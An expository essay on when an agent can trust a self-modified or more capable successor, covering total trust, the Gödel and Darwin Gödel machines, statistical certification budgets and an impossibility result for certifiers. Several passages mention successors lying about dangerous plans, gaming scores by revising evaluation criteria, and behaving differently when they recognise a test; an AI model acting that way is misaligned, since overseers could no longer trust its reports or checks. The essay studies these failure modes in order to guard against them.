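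A popular revision of van Fraassen's principle tells you to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning what its own opinion was. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too permissive. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the successor is 20% confident that it is safe when it is safe, but 80% confident that it is safe when it is dangerous. If the successor learned that its own confidence was 20%, it would conclude that the plan was safe, just as you would. The revised principle therefore lets you count it as an expert. But this successor goes ahead exactly when the plan is dangerous, so if a dangerous plan would lose 10, it loses 5 on average.

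### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition that avoids both problems, which they call *total trust*:

**For every quantity X and every number t, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your estimate of X is at least t.**

The quantity might be tomorrow's rainfall or the profit from a plan. It can also be a number that is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the condition covers probabilities too. The condition allows your belief to differ from the expert's, as in the first example, where you became certain when the successor was 90% confident.

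By a theorem for cases with finitely many possibilities, you totally trust an expert exactly when you would be at least as happy for the expert to make any decision for you as to make it yourself without the expert's opinion. To see why total trust makes you willing to defer, suppose there are only two options, X and Y, and ignore ties. You would choose Y on your own, but the expert chooses X whenever it expects X to have the higher value. Total trust means that, given that the expert's estimate of X − Y is at least 0, your own estimate is at least 0 too, so you don't expect to lose by letting the expert switch to X.

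For the converse, suppose total trust fails because your estimate of X, given that the expert's is at least 10, is only 8. If the choice is between X and a fixed payment just under 10, the expert will choose X in exactly the cases where you think it is worth 8, so you expect to do better by always taking the payment yourself than by deferring.

The condition has to cover all quantities, not just probabilities. Dorst and colleagues describe a case in which you would follow the expert's lead on the probability of every claim, and still expect to lose by letting it choose. You assign probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27% to three possibilities. A bet pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so you expect to lose 0.26. But the expert expects to win whichever of its possible opinions it has, so it will always take the bet.

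Total trust also depends on your own opinions. Suppose you start out 95% confident that the plan is safe, and a dangerous plan would lose 100. You expect to gain 4.5 by going ahead, but the successor will refuse even if it is 90% confident. Dorst and colleagues prove that you can totally trust an expert only if your probabilities are an average of those it might have. An agent that is surer of something than the expert could be will sometimes prefer to decide for itself.

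Similarly, each of the expert's possible opinions must be a weighted average of both the opinion it would hold if it were sure of its own reliability and the other opinions it takes seriously. The successor's 90% meets this condition because it is seven-eighths of 100% plus one-eighth of 20%. The condition sets exact limits on how an expert's doubts about itself may affect its judgement.

Dorst and colleagues also show that you totally trust an expert exactly when you expect its estimates to be more accurate than yours by every measure in a very broad class. A single measure is not enough, because you may expect an expert's predictions to get a better average score than yours and still have good reason not to let it decide for you.

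### What could warrant trust

These results clarify what it means to trust another agent, but they don't show when that agent deserves trust. In the example, you supposed that the successor would be 90% confident if the plan was safe and 20% confident if it was dangerous. If it is actually 90% confident in both cases, it will always go ahead. If the possible loss is 20, you will then lose 5 on average instead of gaining 5. Your trust was coherent, but it rested on a false belief about the successor. Similarly, an agent that has adopted PA + ¬Con(PA) could coherently trust a successor that makes the same mistake.

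Dorst and colleagues leave a version of this question open. They ask why evidence, objective chances or rational opinions have the features an expert must have. One such feature is that an expert who is certain of something must also be certain that it is certain. An agent might be able to check a successor's design for this feature, which would rule out some bad successors. But how the successor's opinions vary with the truth matters more, and the agent can't learn this from the opinions alone.

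An agent's trust in its own later choices is a good candidate for entitlement. Anyone who makes a multi-step plan presupposes that they will act sensibly later, and any attempt to prove this in advance would rely on the reasoning being trusted. Wright's conditions may therefore permit the trust, unless the agent foresees something like the drug. This would give Faith in Joint Argmax some warrant, though only for expecting sensible choices, not for knowing their exact value. Trusting an unfamiliar successor is more like Norman trusting his clairvoyance, and the agent needs a positive reason to start relying on it.

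Knowing how the successor chooses can give the agent a reason to defer to it, as it did for Deep Blue's programmers. But chess has fixed rules, which the programmers did not doubt. If the successor reasons in T′, knowing how it chooses includes knowing that it accepts whatever T′ proves. The agent therefore still needs some justification for T′ itself, even if it looks at the successor's decisions instead of its axioms.

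Standard probability theory is also a poor fit for trust in a better mathematician, because it assumes an agent already knows every theorem and so could learn nothing from one that only calculates faster. Logical inductors do not have this limitation. *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of the research fellowship programme MATS, describes how Demski has moved from perfecting decision theory to a model with two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI, and Demski asks when the first should trust the second. A logical inductor trusts its own later judgement, but this does not settle when it should trust a different inductor.

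### Trusting beliefs and trusting aims

In all these results, the agent that makes the decision pursues the aims of the agent that defers to it. The updateless agent's later self has the same utility function, and Dorst and colleagues' expert chooses using its own probabilities but your values. Total trust is therefore trust in an agent's beliefs, and is not a reason to let an agent with different values decide for you.

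If a successor's aims differ enough from yours, better beliefs make matters worse. Suppose again that the plan gains you 10 if it is safe and loses you 20 if it is dangerous, but that the successor gains whatever you lose, and vice versa. If it knows nothing about the plan, it goes ahead because it expects to gain 5, and you lose 5 on average. If it knows exactly which plans are dangerous, it goes ahead with only those, and you lose 10 on average. Aims don't have to be opposed to cause harm. A successor that cares only about a small benefit it gets from every plan that goes ahead will always go ahead, however much it knows. Evidence that a successor is an excellent mathematician is therefore not enough to justify letting it act.

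An agent might try to use a more capable successor's knowledge without trusting its aims, by asking for its opinion and then making the decision itself. This works only if the successor answers honestly, and a successor with opposed aims would have reason to call dangerous plans safe.

This problem affects proofs less. An agent that reasons in T can check a proof in T no matter who wrote it or why, although a successor with other aims may still choose which theorems to reveal. If the proof is in T′, checking it shows only that T′ proves the theorem. The agent still needs justification for accepting T′, but it does not need to trust the successor's motives. Adopting T′ therefore requires less trust than handing decisions to a successor that reasons in T′.

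An agent that writes its successor's code can copy its own goal into that code, as the parents do in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model. If someone else built the successor, or if the successor acquired its aims through training, the agent may have to infer those aims from its behavior.

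## Accepting a successor on its record in tests

An agent can judge a successor by setting it tasks and counting how many it completes, instead of examining how it reasons. The best-known early design for a self-modifying machine ruled this out by requiring a proof before every change.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. One part of the program deals with the outside world, using whatever method its designers chose. The other part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code and what the designers know about the environment. The axioms also define a utility function, which measures success by, for example, the total reward over the machine's lifetime, and takes into account how much computation the machine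 uses.

The search looks for a piece of code that would carry out a rewrite, together with a proof of this statement:

**Running the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.**

When the machine finds such a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof search. Leaving the program as it is would mean continuing to search, so the proof also shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal in this sense. Some of these proofs could be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to make, the machine may be able to prove that it is worthwhile without calculating either utility.

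Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be sound, at least in what they imply about utility. Consistent axioms can still misdescribe the environment, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite will help. The Löbian obstacle also returns whenever the benefit of a rewrite depends on the new proof search finding only true theorems. The design offers no obvious route to a stronger theory either. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might change its axioms, but his example is adding theorems that it can already derive.

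The machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove to be one. This does not worry Schmidhuber, because humans could not do much without a proof either. But engineers often improve programs by trying a change and measuring the result. In Schmidhuber's earlier work, a learning program used a similar method, undoing changes to itself that had not led to faster reward.

Proofs are especially hard to find for systems built around large language models. If a rewrite gives a coding agent a new tool for testing its code, the tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on how its language model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to work this out. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews the systems that followed and finds that practical designs have replaced proof with statistical approximations.

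### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system in Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Darwin Gödel Machine*, accepts test results in place of proofs. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model stays the same throughout, and only the program around it changes. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
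2. Another language model reads the logs of the parent's tests and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent adds the improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

A new agent can enter the archive without beating its parent. This was useful, because two ancestors of one of the best agents had scored lower than their parents.

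Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains problems from real Python projects, while Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The system ran for 80 rounds on each. They also ran three restricted versions for comparison:

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent from the full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every rewrite | 39.0% | 28.0% |
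| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. The third row suggests that agents better at programming were also better at rewriting themselves, as Zhang and colleagues had assumed. The changes were fairly ordinary. For example, one agent became able to replace a single passage in a file, where the first agent had to overwrite the whole file. Others made several attempts at a task and chose the best one.

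These scores come from samples of the benchmarks, and the system used the same samples to choose its agents. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks and the first agent 14.2%, a gain of 16.5 points, compared with 24 on the sample. Some decline is normal after picking the highest of many noisy scores. The gains also carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the program developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the original program. The program developed on Polyglot gained little more than one point when Zhang and colleagues tried it with two other models.

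### A budget for mistakes

An agent that keeps every change that raises its score will keep some that raised it by chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that revised their own instructions and were scored on the same 40 problems every round. When no real improvement was available, the models still made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these did not help on new problems. The experiment was small, but the danger is general. If each of 100 useless changes independently has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

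Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead limit the chance of *ever* accepting a change that does not help. Suppose the limit is 5%. One way to divide it is to allow the kth test an error probability of

αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first k shares add up to 0.05 × k/(k + 1), which is always less than 0.05. The probability of at least one mistake is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of the individual mistakes, so the limit holds for any number of tests, even if earlier results influence later proposals.

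For each proposed change, the agent does the following:

1. It develops the change in any way it likes, using any data.
2. It freezes the new version, the current version and the rule for scoring them.
3. It sets aside the next share of the budget, which it cannot recover if the change fails.
4. It tries both versions on fresh tasks, and accepts the new one only if the evidence is strong enough for that share.

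The agent can measure the evidence with a series of imaginary bets. It starts with $1. Whenever only one version succeeds at a task, the agent bets half its money at even odds that the new version was the one that succeeded. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and a theorem of Jean Ville's implies that the chance of ever reaching $1/α is at most α. The first test allows a 0.025 chance of wrongly accepting the change, so the agent accepts it if the money reaches $40. The agent can check the total after every task and stop as soon as it reaches that amount.

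| Test | Allowed error | Total allowed so far | Money needed | Wins needed in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | $40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 | $120 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0455 | $2,200 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0495 | $202,000 | 31 |

For a change that wins almost every comparison, the hundredth test is only about three times as long as the first. Small improvements are much harder to confirm. Wu and colleagues calculate that if their version of the tenth test stops after 512 comparisons, a change that wins 55% of comparisons would pass only 4.6% of the time. No valid test of that length could pass such a change more than 14.6% of the time.

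In the first experiment, a program estimated the areas under 36 curves and could change how finely it divided each one. There were 2,000 simulated runs, each with 40 proposed changes. When the program accepted any change that did better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of runs included a harmful change. With the budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the program needed almost nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change at the 5% level, with no overall limit, also produced no mistakes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the budget. When the program had to be more accurate to count as successful, even the eight-task check made no mistakes.

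The second experiment used artificial changes of known size. The budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to at most 0.2%, but almost all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and it also blocked real improvements. In the settings where every available improvement was small, the agent accepted about 0.3 improvements per run instead of 1.3 and got about a quarter of the total gain.

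In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and considered two changes to it. The first, further training in smaller steps, improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 test draws, and they accepted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development but was no better in the test, so they rejected it. This shows that the procedure can work with a real learning system, but two decisions are too few to show how often it goes wrong. Wu and colleagues now treat their earlier, longer training runs as exploratory, not as certified improvements.

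The guarantee applies only to the chosen score on the chosen kind of task, and only if the agent can't alter the test or the record of how much of its budget it has used. A fixed budget may also eventually stop the agent from improving. Wu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including a limit on how much evidence each test can provide, the agent will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes.

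*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds the budget into a larger system. Sengupta notes that when an agent changes, the data it produces and learns from change too, but most of the statistical guarantees assume that the data do not depend on the agent. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantees hold in the combined system. The live coding experiments left out the part that uses the budget because it took too long to run.

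### An impossible certifier

No automatic test can rule out every mistake. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) defines a certifier as a program that compares a current program p with a proposed replacement q, and always finishes by accepting or rejecting q. A certifier is *reliable* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. The paper proves that no certifier is both reliable and complete for all programs, even if "q is an improvement" means only that q outputs 1 and p does not.

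1. Suppose V is a reliable and complete certifier, and let p be a program that outputs 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs V on p and q. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. (A theorem of Stephen Kleene's allows a program to refer to its own code like this, much as the diagonal lemma allows a sentence to refer to itself.)
3. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so V is not reliable.
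4. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

The same argument works for any measure of performance that depends only on what programs do, provided that some program does better than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. They also consider a program that only has to find one improvement in any list of proposals that contains one. They prove that if the program always finishes, then for some list it will either miss the improvement or choose a proposal that isn't one.

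The theorem covers some kinds of check but not others:

| Kind of check | Ruled out? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, reliable and complete for all programs | Yes | The proof above |
| Uses chance and is wrong at most a third of the time | Yes | One could calculate its chance of accepting each proposal and so build an ordinary certifier |
| Keeps its code secret | Yes | There is still a program that it misjudges, though it may be hard to find |
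| Remembers earlier decisions | Yes | The proof applies to each state of its memory |
| Requires a proof of improvement | No | It can be reliable, but misses infinitely many improvements |
| Sets a time limit and considers a fixed number of proposals | No | It judges only what happens within the limit |
| Asks a person | No | The theorem covers only algorithms |

The last row does not mean that people are both reliable and complete, only that this theorem doesn't show otherwise.

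The theorem rules out only a certifier that is both reliable and complete, since one that rejects everything is reliable and one that accepts everything is complete. An agent choosing a successor has little need for completeness, because missing many improvements is acceptable if it avoids a disastrous mistake. Schmidhuber's machine was never complete, and the statistical version both misses some improvements and carries a small risk of error. No better test could have avoided both problems for every possible program.

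### When the score rises and the ability falls

A check with a time limit can be reliable and complete for the score it measures, but that score may not be what the agent cares about. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the two diverge badly. In a small case, a test has ten tasks and a time limit, and the first version of a program solves every task slightly too late. Each update raises the score by making the program fast enough on one more task, but leaves it unable to solve another even without the time limit.

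| Updates | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Test score | Tasks it can solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A check that accepts an update exactly when the score rises would accept all five updates, yet by the end the program can solve only half as many tasks as at the start. A statistical certificate would not help, because the score really does rise every time. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss in this case.

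In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop a language model from describing the results of tools it had not used. One agent partly fixed the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score without fixing it, so choosing by score alone would have selected the wrong agent.

The problem gets worse if a system can also change how it improves itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) points out that if the system revises its evaluation criteria, its score may rise only because the criteria changed. Changing the improvement process can also invalidate earlier checks.

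### Proving some properties and testing the rest

An agent can prove some things about a change without proving that the change is beneficial. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), an invited paper at the logic conference LICS, each modification must come with a proof that it has certain chosen properties, and a small, trusted program checks that proof. The change can come from a person, a language model or a random search, because the program needs to check only the proof.

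Amin's main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Those programs can change the interpreter's rules while they are running. In its language, (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2. One proposed change lets a number take the place of the plus sign, so that (2 3 4) means 2 × 3 × 4. The system accepts this change because it comes with a proof, which Lean checks, that it extends the language without altering what was already there, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system refuses another proposal, which would double every numerical result, because it has no such proof.

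Researchers largely abandoned languages that could change themselves so freely because they were too hard to reason about. Amin argues that trying again is justified because proof checkers are becoming practical for large systems and language models can write a change and its proof together. A mistake by the model does little harm, because the checker will reject a faulty proof. Proving that old programs still work should also usually be easier than proving that a change will increase utility over a whole lifetime, since it requires no axioms about the environment. Tests can then show whether the change is useful.

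The approach protects only properties that someone has chosen and can state exactly. Stating them exactly is realistic for an interpreter but much harder for a neural network, since a designer may not be able to express "gives good advice" as a formula.

The property in Amin's example would also prevent an agent from adopting a stronger theory. T′ is a *conservative extension* of T if it proves nothing new in T's language. T plus Con(T) is not one, because it proves Con(T). A checker that allowed only conservative extensions would therefore reject even this small step. Amin's system can modify the checker itself, but another checker one level up has to approve the change, and trust in the highest checker still needs justification. Amin lists the theory of such repeated changes as an open question.

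One can also check a successor's results instead of its code. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent rewrites its own tools and methods for finding proofs, but a problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts the proof. A bad rewrite may leave the agent unable to prove anything, but it can't make a wrong proof count as correct. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have such a dependable check for every result.

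### Why an agent is harder to test than an axiom

Testing a successor is like supporting an axiom by its consequences, because both involve checking some cases and drawing a conclusion about the rest. But the evidence about a successor can be more precise. If the tests are a random sample of the tasks it will face, they can be used to estimate its failure rate. A successor that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 tests in a row, so after 300 straight successes an agent can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Nobody can take a comparable sample of the consequences of projective determinacy, because most of them can't be checked independently.

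But this estimate applies only to tasks like those in the sample. A successor that is excellent at arithmetic may be poor at planning. An agent often wants a more capable successor for tasks that it cannot do itself, and may be unable to tell whether the successor has done them well. By contrast, good evidence that an axiom is true supports all its consequences, even those unlike any that people have checked, because a true axiom has no false consequences.

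Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. To be equally confident that a successor fails less than once in a million tasks, the agent would need about three million successes in a row. Running that many tests is impractical if each one is expensive, and reckless if a single failure could do serious harm.

An axiom stays the same, but a successor may keep learning or rewrite itself after passing its tests, in which case its record describes an earlier version. A successor also acts on its aims as well as its beliefs, so an agent has to find out more than whether those beliefs are true. Moser and colleagues stress that a candidate's behaviour can depend on the check it faces, so a successor, unlike an axiom, may behave differently when it recognises a test.

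Even a successor that behaves the same in tests as elsewhere could pass every test while reasoning in PA + ¬Con(PA). This theory falsely implies that a search for a contradiction in PA will eventually end, and no finite test can show that the search never ends. A good test record can therefore justify giving the successor more tasks with deadlines, but not adopting its theory.
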